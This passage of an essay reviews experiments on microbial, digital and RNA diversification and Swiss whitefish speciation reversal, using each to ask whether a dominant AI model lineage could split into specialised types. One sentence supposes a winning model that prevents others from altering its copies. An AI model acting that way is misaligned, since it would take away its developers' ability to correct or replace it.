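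These newcomers differed from the residents by more than small mutations, so the pair withstood large genetic changes as well as small ones. That makes it more secure than pairs of specialists that persist only because no intermediate type has arisen yet. Having two strains rather than three also fits the limit that Geritz and colleagues derived, since the strains affect one another through two foods, glucose and acetate. But the simulation included no strain that could beat either trade-off. It shows only that the pair is evolutionarily stable if both trade-offs hold, and it did not test whether they do.

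The best evidence for this is the experiment itself. A fast strain would take over Ara-2 if it released no acetate or could switch to acetate without delay. L and S have coexisted for more than 50,000 generations, according to Großkopf and colleagues, and neither kind of fast strain has appeared in that time.

Großkopf and colleagues also reproduced the split in a detailed simulation of *E. coli* metabolism. Random mutations changed how fast a cell took up each substance, and the only general constraint was a cap on total uptake. A typical run began with identical cells and produced more than 90,000 genetic variants, twelve of which became common. Variants that took up more glucose and released more acetate appeared first. As acetate accumulated, others appeared that took up more acetate and less glucose. After about 2,000 simulated generations, no new variant could displace either group.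 When each mutation changed uptake by a smaller amount, the same two specialists evolved but took much longer.

Neither simulation started with a second niche. In the model of Mukherjee and colleagues, strains that grow more slowly than a threshold rate, λ₀, release no acetate and can't coexist. Selection for faster growth carries the population past that threshold, and the acetate it then releases can support a slower strain. Evolutionary branching follows a similar sequence.

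### After the split

L and S became less alike as they evolved. Großkopf and colleagues compared samples from different stages of the experiment. Later S strains grew faster on acetate than earlier ones, with a shorter lag, but more slowly on glucose. L showed the opposite trends, and an L strain from generation 50,000 grew on acetate about as weakly as the ancestor had. Unlike the real bacteria, the glucose specialists in the researchers' simulation lost the ability to use acetate altogether.

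Ascensao and colleagues looked for the beginnings of this divergence. They took the original ancestor, along with L and S strains from less than 500 generations after the split, and disabled nearly every gene that the bacteria could live without, one gene per cell. Then they measured how each loss changed the cells' growth. When L and S grew together in the same flask, the effect of losing a gene in one strain barely predicted the effect of losing it in the other. The two strains were in identical conditions, so the difference must have come from the mutations they already carried.

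S also had larger improvements available than L. Ascensao and colleagues suggest that this is because S had just begun to use acetate, whereas L had inherited a way of life the population had been refining for 6,000 generations. The value of most beneficial gene losses changed with the mix of L and S. The method tests only the effects of disabling genes, so it misses the many useful mutations that alter a gene without disabling it.

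### How common and how repeatable such splits are

Two lineages coexisting in one flask could be a fluke. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced frozen samples from all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals. According to Ascensao and colleagues, this sequencing showed that two lineages had coexisted for tens of thousands of generations in nine of the twelve.

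Good and colleagues inferred this from the histories of mutations, without having to separate the strains. When all the cells in a flask compete for the same thing, a useful mutation either dies out or spreads until every cell has it. If two lineages coexist, a mutation that arises in one can spread through that lineage and no further. For instance, it might rise to 30% of the population and stay there, while other mutations spread through the remaining 70%. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* describes the statistical model that Good and colleagues used to sort the mutations into those that arose before the split, those in the larger lineage and those in the smaller one.

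Some of these patterns can be explained without different niches. Two lineages with different beneficial mutations can delay each other's takeover for a while, even though one will eventually displace the other. But in some populations, mutations kept spreading within each lineage for over 10,000 generations and never spread through the whole population. Lineages competing for the same niche are unlikely to coexist for that long, which suggests that these lineages had different niches.

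The sequences don't show what those niches were. Huang and colleagues note that almost nobody has measured how the other pairs of strains live. Many of them carry mutations in the same genes, which suggests a common mechanism, but whether acetate is involved in all nine cases is still unknown. Some pairs also don't last. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) describes a coexistence in the population Ara-1 that ended after more than 6,000 generations. Wong and Good (2026) call this kind of coexistence "quasi-stable" because later mutations can shift the balance between the types.

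*Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (Herron and Doebeli, 2013) examines this kind of split more closely in a separate set of experiments. Three populations each started from one strain and evolved for more than 1,000 generations. All three split into a slow switcher, which grows quickly on glucose but uses acetate poorly, and a fast switcher, which moves on to acetate with little delay. These two types closely resemble L and S, respectively.

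Herron and Doebeli sequenced two bacteria of each type from each of the three populations, along with sixteen samples from different times. All six slow switchers had mutations in the same three genes. In one population the two slow switchers shared no mutations, so they had evolved separately from the ancestor. Slow switchers therefore evolved four times independently, each time through mutations in those three genes. The fast switchers were less uniform. Each had six to ten mutations, and no gene had mutated in the fast switchers of all three populations.

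The order of events was similar too. Mutations characteristic of slow switchers spread first and had reached more than 65% of each population by generation 342. Herron and Doebeli infer that this left more acetate in the flasks late in the day. The fast switchers' mutations began to spread only then. After these had passed 15%, new mutations appeared among the slow switchers, all in one gene where none had been detected before. Each type seems to have changed the conditions under which the other evolved.

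This is good evidence that a split can happen repeatedly and in a predictable order. It is weaker evidence that waste from a successful strain is enough to cause one, because the researchers supplied acetate as well as glucose from the first day. The slow switchers enlarged a second niche that already existed, whereas the bacteria in the LTEE had to create the whole niche themselves. The amount of acetate evidently matters, since both types survived in Herron and Doebeli's flasks, but the large dose added by Mukherjee and colleagues wiped out L.

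### The parts an AI lineage would have to fill

L outcompeted S for glucose, but the acetate L released gave S a way to survive. S persisted only because L couldn't grow fast without releasing acetate and couldn't use the acetate as promptly as S did. If L could do either, the number of S cells per L cell in the earlier example would halve every day, falling from one per five to below one per million in eighteen days. Huang and colleagues state the general requirement that two types can share an environment with a single supplied food only if one of them creates a niche that it can't itself occupy.

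S partly depends on L, even though the two have separate lines of descent. S can live on glucose alone, so it would survive if L vanished. But while L is present, S needs L's acetate to persist, and the number of L cells largely determines how many S cells there can be. L doesn't depend on S in the same way.

Applying this case to AI requires a counterpart for each of these parts. The glucose would be work that all the descendants of a winning model can do and that the best of them captures. The acetate would be something the leading model leaves behind because it is so good at that work, such as a growing pile of code that somebody has to check, or customers too small to be worth its running costs. The daily famine has no obvious counterpart. S benefits from switching quickly only because the glucose runs out every day, and if the main kind of work never ran short, a model that relied on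 the leftovers might never get its turn.

It is harder to find AI equivalents for the two constraints. One would have to make the by-product unavoidable, even for a developer who wanted to eliminate it. The other would have to make the leading model worse at using the leftovers because it is better at the main work. In *E. coli*, both constraints come from the cell's chemistry, and random mutation has not overcome them in more than 50,000 generations. AI developers can deliberately look for ways around a constraint, and they can redesign a model from scratch. Which trade-offs between AI models would persist even when people tried to remove them?

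## When one of two coexisting strains disappears

L and S have lived together in the population Ara-2 for more than 50,000 generations. Two other populations in Lenski's experiment, Ara-1 and Ara-3, also held a pair of coexisting lineages for thousands of generations and then lost one of them. In Ara-1, the surviving lineage outcompeted the other, while in Ara-3 a laboratory accident seems to have caused the loss. An AI lineage that had split into types could lose one in either way, and the cause would affect whether the lost type could come back.

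### How one lineage overtook another in Ara-1

Maddamsetti and colleagues reconstructed the history of Ara-1 by following 42 mutations through frozen samples up to generation 20,000. Two lineages, C1 and C2, began to spread soon after generation 5,000. C1 held a clear majority by generation 8,000 and kept it for most of the next few thousand generations. Then it crashed, recovered sharply, crashed again and was extinct by generation 15,000. Later samples contain no trace of C1, so we know that Ara-1 split only because earlier samples were frozen.

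Evenly matched lineages can coexist for a while without separate niches, but Maddamsetti and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the coexistence in Ara-1. Improved variants swept through Ara-1 quickly before and after this episode, and simple competition wouldn't explain why the lead switched so abruptly between the lineages. The team suspected that each lineage had an advantage when rare.

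To test this, they took one bacterium from each lineage at generation 7,500 and grew mixtures of their descendants for six days, starting at ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1, with twelve cultures for each ratio. Neither lineage had a measurable advantage at any ratio, although the two bacteria differed by at least nine mutations. In the same test on bacteria from generation 10,000, C2 grew 5.4% faster than C1 when it started as 10% of the mixture, 2.9% faster at 50% and 0.9% faster at 90%. The lineages had therefore been separate for thousands of generations before the interaction became strong enough to measure.

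C2 won at all three ratios. A straight line through the three results gives C2 a lead of about 5.9% when it is very rare and about 0.3% when C1 is nearly gone, so C1 benefited from being rare, but perhaps not enough to survive. Maddamsetti and colleagues think C1 might still have held on at less than 5% of the population, and the measurements don't rule that out.

The shrinking lead would have slowed the takeover. With a 5.4% lead, the ratio of C2 to C1 grows tenfold in about 60 generations, but with a 0.9% lead this takes about 370. That explains a delay of hundreds of generations but not thousands, so something else must also have kept C1 from disappearing. C1 was probably gaining useful mutations of its own. The bacteria in the test may also have been unrepresentative, since C1 still made up about half of the real population at generation 10,000.

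Continued adaptation can end a coexistence without changing the interaction that sustains it. Suppose a mutation makes one lineage grow faster under all conditions. Its rival still does better when rare than when common, but it now does worse than before at every frequency. After enough such mutations, the rival declines even when rare, and it disappears. In the mixtures from generation 10,000, C2's lead varied by about 5.6 percentage points from its worst case to its best. Two lineages with that much frequency dependence can coexist only while their general abilities stay within a range of about 5.6 points. Maddamsetti and colleagues note that single beneficial mutations in this experiment typically increase fitness by 1% to 10%, so one or two could be enough to end the coexistence.

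L and S also kept gaining mutations, and their proportions swung widely, but their frequency dependence was strong enough for both to survive. Whether a pair lasts therefore depends on how large the advantage of being rare is compared with the improvements that keep arriving. The existence of such an advantage is a poor guide because it is so common. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs tested, all of which involved beneficial mutations from early generations of the LTEE.

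### A stable pair that cannot withstand new variants

Computer simulations show more directly how two types can be ecologically stable without being evolutionarily stable. In *Beware batch culture*, Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues (2017) simulated organisms whose genomes encode chemical reactions. Each organism takes in substances, converts them into others and releases some, mostly when it dies. Only one substance comes from outside. Mutations can add, remove or alter reactions, and the program imposes no fixed trade-off between foods.

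Twelve populations received food in regular bursts, as in the LTEE, and another twelve received a constant trickle. Each evolved for about 50,000 generations. Organisms that lived on others' by-products soon appeared under both conditions. Five of the twelve populations fed in regular bursts ended up with two long-separated types, a producer that lived on the supplied food and a scavenger that lived on what the producer released. None of the populations with a constant supply did, and bursts at irregular intervals didn't support lasting pairs either.

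When food arrives in regular bursts, periods rich in that food alternate with periods rich in by-products. With a constant supply, both foods are always present, and a mutant that improves on the producer can spread through the whole population.

Rocabert and colleagues then moved the five successful pairs from bursts to a constant supply and ran each one ten times. Each type kept its advantage when rare for hundreds of generations, so an ecologist testing the pairs during that time would have judged them stable. But in half of the runs the pair eventually broke down, and in most of those the scavenger died out. The same pairs survived in 78% of runs under regular bursts. Pairs that had only just split survived in 6% of runs under a constant supply and 18% under bursts. Types that had specialized for longer were more likely to persist, although the researchers suspect that restarting the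 food cycle also disrupted the younger pairs.

In one of the populations, the producer made eight important substances, and the scavenger ate four of them. When food came in bursts, the producer had to make many different substances because a large build-up of any one would kill it. A constant supply reduced that danger, and mutants that made fewer substances took over. Whenever the producer stopped making one of the four substances that the scavenger ate, the scavenger died out, but it survived when the producer dropped only the other substances.

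So the producer eliminated the scavenger without taking over its niche. The niche disappeared as a side effect of the producer becoming better at its own way of life. The same could happen to an AI model that specializes in correcting a leading model's mistakes. If the next version of the leading model stopped making those mistakes, the specialist would have nothing left to correct, even though the leading model had never competed for its work.

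In an evolutionarily stable pair, a mutation that sweeps through one type does not displace the other. Herron and Doebeli observed this in bacteria. In one of their populations, a mutation spread rapidly through the fast switchers and then levelled off, although no competing mutation had arisen to stop it. It did not displace the slow switchers because they occupied a different niche.

In simulations, Mukherjee and colleagues found pairs of strains that withstood even large genetic changes, but their program forced every new strain to obey two trade-offs. Rocabert and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier mathematical model, which predicted that cross-feeding should evolve more easily under a constant supply, didn't allow an organism to become good at both foods. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a mutant can escape the trade-off.

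Experiments with real bacteria haven't settled this. Cross-feeding pairs of *E. coli* have persisted under a constant supply of glucose, but those experiments ran for at most 1,900 generations. The simulated pairs that broke down under a constant supply lasted an average of roughly 14,000 generations if long established and 4,000 if new. These figures come from populations of about a thousand organisms with an invented chemistry, so they don't predict how long *E. coli* pairs would last. But they suggest that even a few thousand generations of coexistence is weak evidence that a pair will last.

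### The strain that vanished from Ara-3

Lenski's flasks contain about thirteen times as much citrate as glucose by weight, but the ancestor couldn't use citrate as food. Around generation 31,000, a variant that could grow on citrate evolved in the population called Ara-3. Its descendants got better at using citrate, and the population grew to several times its former size.

The citrate users eliminated most of the other lineages in the flask, but one lineage of non-users survived. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. The protein that brings citrate into the cell sends another substance out in exchange, usually succinate, fumarate or malate. With citrate and these substances, the flask now offered at least five foods instead of one, and the non-users evolved to live partly on the released substances.

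This adaptation made the non-users worse at competing for glucose and lowered their fitness when no citrate users were present. They had survived by becoming dependent on the citrate users. The two lineages had separated more than 10,000 generations before any cell could grow on citrate, so Ara-3 is an example of an existing rival that adapted and survived, rather than a winner that split.

The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, until the non-users disappeared. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, found them in every sample they tested up to generation 43,500 and in none from generation 44,000 onwards. Before the extinction, about 6% of the colonies they tested were non-users, with no sign of a decline. A genetic test confirmed that the whole lineage had gone, and that its members had not instead evolved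 to use citrate or lost the ability to form colonies.

Turner and colleagues expected that the citrate users had evolved to exclude the non-users. The citrate users were more numerous, mutated faster, and had begun to eat the leftovers. A beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread in this experiment, so the mutants responsible should already have been common at generation 43,500. If so, the extinction should happen again whenever the researchers restarted the population from that sample.

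Researchers restarted the population twenty times from generation 43,500 and twenty times from generation 40,000, for 500 generations each. The strain that didn't use citrate survived in all forty replays. It also survived in another replay that started from generation 43,000 and ran for 2,500 generations. Twenty survivals in twenty replays from one starting generation are compatible with an extinction chance as high as 14% per replay, at the 95% confidence level. The replays make it very unlikely that extinction was inevitable, but they don't rule out that the citrate users would occasionally drive the other strain extinct.

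In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues tested that possibility by adding a non-user from generation 43,000 to citrate users from before and after the extinction. They started some cultures with about 3,000 non-users per millilitre (roughly 0.001% of the population) and others with about 30 million (10%). After a week, cultures with a single strain of citrate users averaged about four million non-users per millilitre, regardless of the starting number. The non-users also re-established themselves in samples of the whole population from generations 44,000, 45,000 and 50,000. If citrate users had driven out the non-users through a lasting improvement, the non-users shouldn't have been able to return.

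Bad luck in the daily transfer can't explain the loss either. More than ten million non-users were in the flask at the end of each day, and each had a 1% chance of transfer to the next flask. The probability that none would be transferred is less than one in 10^43,000. Turner and colleagues conclude that something rare must have gone wrong, such as soap residue in a flask or a problem with the water. The non-users were more vulnerable because there were fewer of them.

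They reached this conclusion by elimination, since no record of an accident exists. They also consider whether a new citrate user spread, drove out the non-users and then lost out to other citrate users, all within 500 generations, but beneficial mutations in this experiment have generally spread too slowly for that. An accident is more plausible, and it means a pair of strains can be well protected against competition and still lose the rarer strain.

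The niche did not stay open. When the researchers added non-users to the population from generation 50,000, the non-users levelled off at about 300,000 per millilitre, less than a tenth of their usual density. Some citrate users had evidently begun to exploit the resources that the non-users had left. To see what would have happened without the extinction, the researchers are continuing one of the restarted populations as the experiment's thirteenth population, Ara-7.

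### Splitting again from a single strain

The citrate users had only partly filled the vacant niche after 6,000 generations. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023) deliberately removed one strain from a pair and saw a new type appear much faster. This is the closest biological parallel to diversity returning after one AI lineage has displaced the others, because the new type descended from the one remaining strain.

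The researchers isolated S from around generation 6,500, soon after it had separated from L, and grew it alone in twelve cultures under conditions like those of the LTEE. After nine days, or about 60 generations, two of the cultures contained large colonies as well as the usual small ones. Genetic tests ruled out contamination, and both colony types bred true for another 30 generations. They named the large-colony type SB, for S-big.

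They repeated the experiment with S from generations 17,000 and 40,000, using 24 cultures of each, and saw no large colonies after 60 generations. When they grew S from any of the three periods in a rich broth, SB appeared within three days in nearly every culture. The abstract of the version published in 2024, reproduced on the LTEE website, describes the strains as having "consistently rediversified". That description fits the results in broth much better than those in the LTEE's own medium, where SB appeared in two of sixty cultures. SB grows better than S in the broth, so rare variants quickly became common enough to see. The variants evidently arise easily, but under the original conditions they seldom become common within 60 generations.

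The researchers then mixed SB with S in the LTEE medium to test whether SB was a separate type with its own niche. SB's advantage over S declined as SB became more common, and many SB strains could increase when rare but not when abundant, as stable coexistence requires. A few showed no clear advantage even when rare, so they may not have been able to coexist with S. All the mixing tests lasted days, so nobody knows how long S and SB would coexist as they evolved further.

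The new pair at first differed from the old one. L takes about two hours to start growing each morning, then outgrows S on glucose. SB from generation 6,500 had little or no advantage over S on glucose but did better than S later in the day, when S had been stronger than L. In bacteria from generation 40,000, SB grew faster on glucose and S did better afterwards, much like the original L and S.

SB from generation 6,500 also differed from L in gene activity, which was much closer to that of its parent S. The researchers found no mutation that all the SB strains shared, so either many different mutations can produce this type or its cause is an inherited change outside the DNA sequence.

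SB could also increase when rare in mixtures with L, at least in some cases. Although it could invade either strain separately, it failed to spread when Ascensao and colleagues added a little of it to a mixture of L and S near their natural balance in Ara-2. A different coexisting pair had been possible all along, but it appeared only once L was gone.

When the researchers isolated L instead of S, they saw no new type. This weakens a hopeful reading of the experiment, because L competes better for glucose and is therefore the better counterpart of a dominant AI model. L may have split too slowly to notice, or into types whose colonies look alike, which the researchers could have missed because they found SB only through its unusual colony size. So far, though, the experiment shows renewed splitting only in S, which had depended on L's leftovers.

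### What a lost type needs in order to return

A lost type can return only if its niche still exists. The cells that couldn't use citrate could re-enter Ara-3 because the citrate users were still releasing food for them. The scavengers in the simulations couldn't have returned, because the producers had stopped making the scavengers' food. Similarly, an AI model that disappeared because its owner went bankrupt could return if its users still needed the same work done. If they had instead left for a better general model, bringing the old one back would achieve little.

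Developers could run the reinvasion test too, because archived weights can serve the same purpose as Lenski's frozen samples. They would offer a discontinued specialist again to a small group of users, without a subsidy, and see whether its share of use grew. If it grew, the specialist had probably disappeared by accident; if not, either a competitor had taken over its niche or the work it did was no longer needed.

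If no copy of the lost type survives, a replacement has to evolve or be built. S was unusually well placed to produce one because its lineage had evolved a mutation rate about a hundred times that of the LTEE's ancestor, although it isn't certain that mutations caused the change to SB. Other innovations are much rarer. The ability to live on citrate evolved in only one of twelve populations, after some 31,000 generations. AI developers don't have to wait for chance mutations, but they do need a model that they are able and allowed to change. If the winning model prevented others from altering its copies, they couldn't turn it into a replacement, however many niches were empty.

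The replacement also has to arrive before the survivor fills the vacant niche. In Ara-3 there was plenty of time, because citrate users could begin to use the vacant resources only through random mutation, and after 6,000 generations they still used them only partly. An AI company would find the niche much sooner. If a specialist in medical coding disappeared, the owner of the leading general model could see which customers had lost their supplier, collect examples of their work and train the next version on them before anyone built a new specialist.

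## Radiations from a single founder, and how they reverse

One vacant niche can let a lost type return, but when several are vacant at once, a single founder can give rise to several new types in a short time, which biologists call an adaptive radiation. *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012) quotes the biologist Dolph Schluter's definition, in which one lineage diversifies into species that exploit different resources and differ in the traits they use to do so. A winning AI model would have to radiate in this sense to bring back much variety. Researchers have watched radiations among bacteria, computer programs and bare molecules, and have traced one reversing in Swiss lakes.

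### What a radiation needs

A founder can't radiate without unused niches. *Geographic and Ecological Dimensions of Host Plant-Associated Genetic Differentiation and Speciation* lists four ways niches open: a species reaches a place without competitors, its competitors die out, it evolves an important new ability, or it creates resources that others can use. The extinction of competitors leaves a niche open only if the surviving species isn't already occupying it. An AI model that displaced its rivals by doing their work better would therefore leave few niches open, except for work that the rivals had never done or that it did badly itself.

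The founder must also fit the niche imperfectly. *Microbial evolution and ecological opportunity in the gut environment* defines ecological opportunity by two conditions. The lineage must be able to survive in the new environment, and its traits must fit that environment poorly enough for selection to change them. A capable general model would easily meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if it already did every kind of work about as well as any specialist could.

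Finally, the founder's descendants have to vary, and competition has to favor the ones that differ, as it does in the model of beak sizes when the competition curve is narrow. Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Intraspecific competition reduces niche width in experimental populations* reports an experiment in which competition narrowed the range of resources that a population used.

### Three types in an unshaken flask

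The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can radiate in three days. In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) founded each population from a single cell in a small vessel containing six millilitres of broth, which they left standing. By the third day, the populations contained bacteria that formed visibly different colonies on agar plates. The populations stayed diverse until the experiment ended on the tenth day.

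Most of the bacteria belonged to one of three types. The smooth type resembled the ancestor and lived in the liquid. Wrinkly spreader cells stuck to one another and to the glass, forming a mat at the surface, where they could reach both the oxygen in the air and the food in the broth. The fuzzy spreader lived at the bottom. All three types appeared in every vessel. In vessels a hundredth the size, the results were much less predictable, which Rainey and Travisano attribute partly to smaller populations producing fewer mutants.

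They then grew the same strain in shaken vessels. Shaking mixes oxygen through the broth and breaks up any mat, so every cell lives under much the same conditions. No new colony types appeared. Since the founder, broth and temperature were the same, the separate niches must have made the difference.

A further experiment tested whether established types still needed those niches. Rainey and Travisano let ten populations diversify for a week, then used a sample from each to start two new ones, one kept still and the other shaken. The still populations remained diverse for another two weeks, while the shaken ones rapidly lost their diversity. When the researchers moved bacteria from the shaken vessels back to still ones after a week, diversity returned. They counted as few as 100 colonies per measurement, so a few wrinkly or fuzzy cells could have survived the shaking unnoticed. The recovery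 may therefore have come from survivors, new mutants or both.

To test whether competition maintained the different types, the researchers introduced each type into a population of each of the others at a ratio of about 1 to 100. A harmless genetic marker let them distinguish descendants of the introduced cells from new mutants of the common type. In five of the six combinations, the rare type grew about 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the common one. Smooth bacteria and wrinkly spreaders could each invade the other, as could smooth bacteria and fuzzy spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders lose their advantage when they become common, because the mat grows too heavy and sinks.

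Fuzzy spreaders failed to invade a population of wrinkly spreaders, so these two types probably would not coexist on their own. Rainey and Travisano think fuzzy spreaders persist because the smooth and wrinkly types limit each other's numbers. They tested only two types at a time, so they didn't show directly that a few fuzzy spreaders could increase in a mixture of the other two.

Other experiments on the same bacterium show how much the founder benefits from arriving first. Fukami and colleagues (2007) added a wrinkly spreader from outside to populations of the smooth founder. If the outsider arrived before the founder or six hours after it, the founder hardly diversified. *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms* (Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues, 2007) likewise concludes that a founder radiates less when residents already fill the niches. *Co‐Existence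 Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that the presence of another species also slows diversification. A winning AI lineage would therefore have more room to radiate if no rival specialists had survived than if a few had.

A market could also lose its niches, as a shaken flask does. This could happen if hospitals, law firms and game studios stopped choosing models by their own tests and all bought through one platform that ranked models by a single overall score.

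### Programs competing for nine resources

Niches can come from separate foods as well as separate places. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) tested whether several foods would be enough to create niches in a thoroughly mixed world. They used Avida, a software environment in which small programs, each a list of 100 instructions, copy themselves. Copying errors change an instruction in about half the copies, and most of these errors are harmful.

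Programs gain energy by performing logic functions, which are simple operations on binary numbers, and this energy lets them reproduce faster. Chow and colleagues rewarded nine functions and linked each to its own resource. The more programs performed a function, the less energy each gained from it. All nine resources flowed in at the same constant rate. The world always held 3,000 programs, and each newborn replaced one at random. The founder could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the functions.

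The researchers varied the resource supply rate a millionfold and ran the experiment 25 times at each level. The number of species was highest at intermediate levels, where new species kept evolving for a while before the number levelled off. The highest final number in any run was six. When resources were very scarce, the reward for a function didn't make up for the effort of performing it, and the programs went on living as their ancestor had. When resources were very plentiful, programs hardly reduced one another's rewards, so being different didn't reduce competition. A single fast-copying species took over, living on the simplest functions.

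Chow and colleagues identified species by ancestry alone, as clusters of closely related programs, and then checked which resources each species used. In the run they describe in detail, all six species used the resources differently. One relied on a single resource and another used five, but each took a larger share of at least one resource than any other species did. Because the researchers hadn't considered resource use when defining the species, these differences are good evidence that the lineages had diverged ecologically.

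They tested stability by switching off mutation and adding a few individuals of one species to a community of the others. The introduced species increased, and all six soon approached steady numbers. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow, 2005) reports that each of the six could invade the other five in this way. This is the full test of coexistence, whereas the bacterial types had been tested only in pairs.

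When mutation was switched on, a new species occasionally evolved that could outcompete two existing ones at once. The number of species then fell, but it often recovered. In one of Chow's tests, an outsider introduced to a stable community of five species replaced one of them. So the number of species was more secure than any one species. This could be enough for multipolarity, provided that the newcomers came under separate control.

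Chow also repeated the experiment with founders that already used all nine resources. These founders better represent the start of an AI lineage, since a base model can usually do a little of everything. Their descendants split into specialists as well, and one such run also reached six species. Evidently a general ancestor can still produce a radiation as long as generality carries a large enough disadvantage. In Avida every function carries some disadvantage, and a program can't grow beyond 100 instructions. Developers can make an AI model larger, and they would have to measure whether it then still has to give up one ability to improve another.

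The effect of plentiful resources is harder to apply to AI, because the population in Avida stayed at 3,000 however plentiful resources were. Operators of AI models would respond to plentiful work by running more copies, until the copies were competing for work again. The result would still apply if something else, such as a chip shortage, limited the number of copies. Every copy could then stay busy with the easiest well-paid work, and operators would have no reason to build specialists in anything harder.

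### Molecules and their parasites

Lineages can coexist without separate places or foods. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, began with one kind of RNA, a molecule that can carry genes as DNA does. This RNA carries the gene for the main part of an enzyme that copies RNA. The researchers mixed it with the cell machinery needed to build the enzyme, so that the RNA could get itself copied. They call an RNA with a complete copy of the gene a host. Copying errors occasionally delete most of the gene, producing a parasite, a shorter RNA that makes no enzyme but is copied by enzymes that hosts make.

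The RNA multiplied inside droplets of water in oil. Every five hours the researchers diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard, so that droplets fused, split and exchanged their contents. The droplets confined a parasite's damage to the hosts in the same droplet. The experiment lasted 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

During the first 120 rounds, new lineages appeared and dominated in turn. Three host lineages eventually replaced the ancestor, but until round 190 their shares swung between undetectable and nearly all of the host RNA. The swings then subsided, and each of the three stayed above 3% in every later sample, with two parasite lineages persisting alongside them. Two further runs, started from a mixture taken about a third of the way through the first, also ended with several hosts and parasites in fairly steady coexistence. They show that later diversification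 is repeatable, but they didn't restart from the single founder.

The steady period lasted only about 50 rounds. An RNA must double about 2.3 times per round to offset the fivefold dilution, so 50 rounds is about 116 doublings, compared with more than 50,000 generations for Lenski's strains L and S.

Mizuuchi and colleagues measured which lineage's enzyme could copy which RNA. At round 120 there were two hosts, and each host's enzyme copied only its own RNA, except that the second host's enzyme also copied one parasite. By round 228 the second host's enzyme could copy all five lineages, which were three hosts and two parasites. The third host made its own enzyme but depended heavily on the second host's. Only the second host's enzyme copied one of the parasites, while all three hosts' enzymes copied the other.

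A computer simulation based on these measurements suggests that each parasite kept one host from eliminating the other. Without the specialist parasite, the second host drove out the first, because it copied itself slightly faster and better resisted the generalist parasite. Without the generalist, the first host drove out the second, because the specialist harmed only the second. The specialist then died out too, because nothing was left to copy it.

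Mizuuchi and colleagues confirmed only part of this in the laboratory. When they left out the second host, the specialist parasite disappeared, as predicted. They couldn't test the removal of either parasite, because the missing RNA soon reappeared through contamination or new mutations. When they combined one purified RNA from each of the five lineages, the third host soon vanished, while the other four lineages lasted for at least 22 rounds. They suspect that some RNA they hadn't isolated was helping the third host in the main experiment.

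Criminals who attack AI models could have a similar effect. If they designed their attacks for the most widely used model, its users would have a reason to switch to a less common one, even if the two models did the same work equally well.

The RNA lineages are distinct but depend heavily on one another. The second host's enzyme copies all the others, and the loss of one member can cause another to collapse. An AI lineage could similarly split into many types that all relied on one of them, for example to generate their training data, and whoever controlled that type would have power over the rest.

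### How the whitefish of the Swiss lakes merged

Whitefish moved into the lakes around the Alps after the glaciers retreated, some 15,000 to 20,000 years ago. *Genomic signatures of relaxed disruptive selection associated with speciation reversal in whitefish* (Hudson, Vonlanthen and colleagues, 2013) describes how the fish radiated separately in several lakes, with up to six species in a single lake. Similar types evolved repeatedly, distinguished by what they ate and when and where they spawned. But the founders were more varied than a single bacterial cell. According to *A taxonomic revision of ten whitefish species*, all these fish descend from a hybrid population formed by two much older lineages.

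Between about 1950 and 1980, sewage and farm run-off loaded many of the lakes with phosphorus. More plankton grew, and the bacteria that decomposed it used up the oxygen near the bottom, where whitefish eggs develop. *Loss of fish species caused by lake eutrophication* (2012), a press release from Eawag, the Swiss research institute behind the main study, reports that species which had fed or spawned in deep water moved into the shallows and interbred with the species already there. Within a few generations they lost much of what had distinguished them.

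That study, *Eutrophication causes speciation reversal in whitefish adaptive radiations* (Vonlanthen, Bittner and colleagues, 2012), compared historical and modern fish from 17 lakes. On average, the number of species had fallen by 38%. That figure doesn't measure merging alone, because species can also disappear when too few young survive, and Vonlanthen and colleagues found evidence of both. In seven lakes the original whitefish had disappeared, and hatchery fish had replaced them. Three deep lakes that had received less pollution kept all their species. Lakes with higher peak phosphorus levels had lost more species, and their surviving species had become more alike. This pattern across many lakes is strong evidence that pollution was the cause, although this was not a randomized experiment.

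Lake Constance provides the most detailed record, because fishery wardens kept whitefish scales for decades and many still carry usable DNA. *Ecological disturbance reduces genomic diversity across an Alpine whitefish adaptive radiation* (Frei, Mwaiko and colleagues, 2023) compares fish from before, during and after the pollution. For each of the three surviving species, the study picked the 50 points in the genome that had best distinguished it from the others. The samples were small, with 5 to 13 fish per species and period, but at almost all of these points the variant typical of the species had since become rarer in it and more common in the other species.

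A fourth species, a deep-water fish known locally as the Kilch, died out in the 1970s or 1980s. *Gone but not forgotten* reports that it had interbred with all three survivors, which still carry pieces of its genome. Some of these pieces probably helped the Kilch live in deep water. The lake is clean again, but the Kilch has not returned, and the survivors have not regained their lost genetic diversity. They do seem to be spreading into unused parts of the lake. *Reversing speciation reversal* reports that their niche has expanded rapidly since the lake recovered, and Frei, Reichlin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Introgression from extinct species facilitates adaptation to its vacated niche* that genes from the Kilch have helped.

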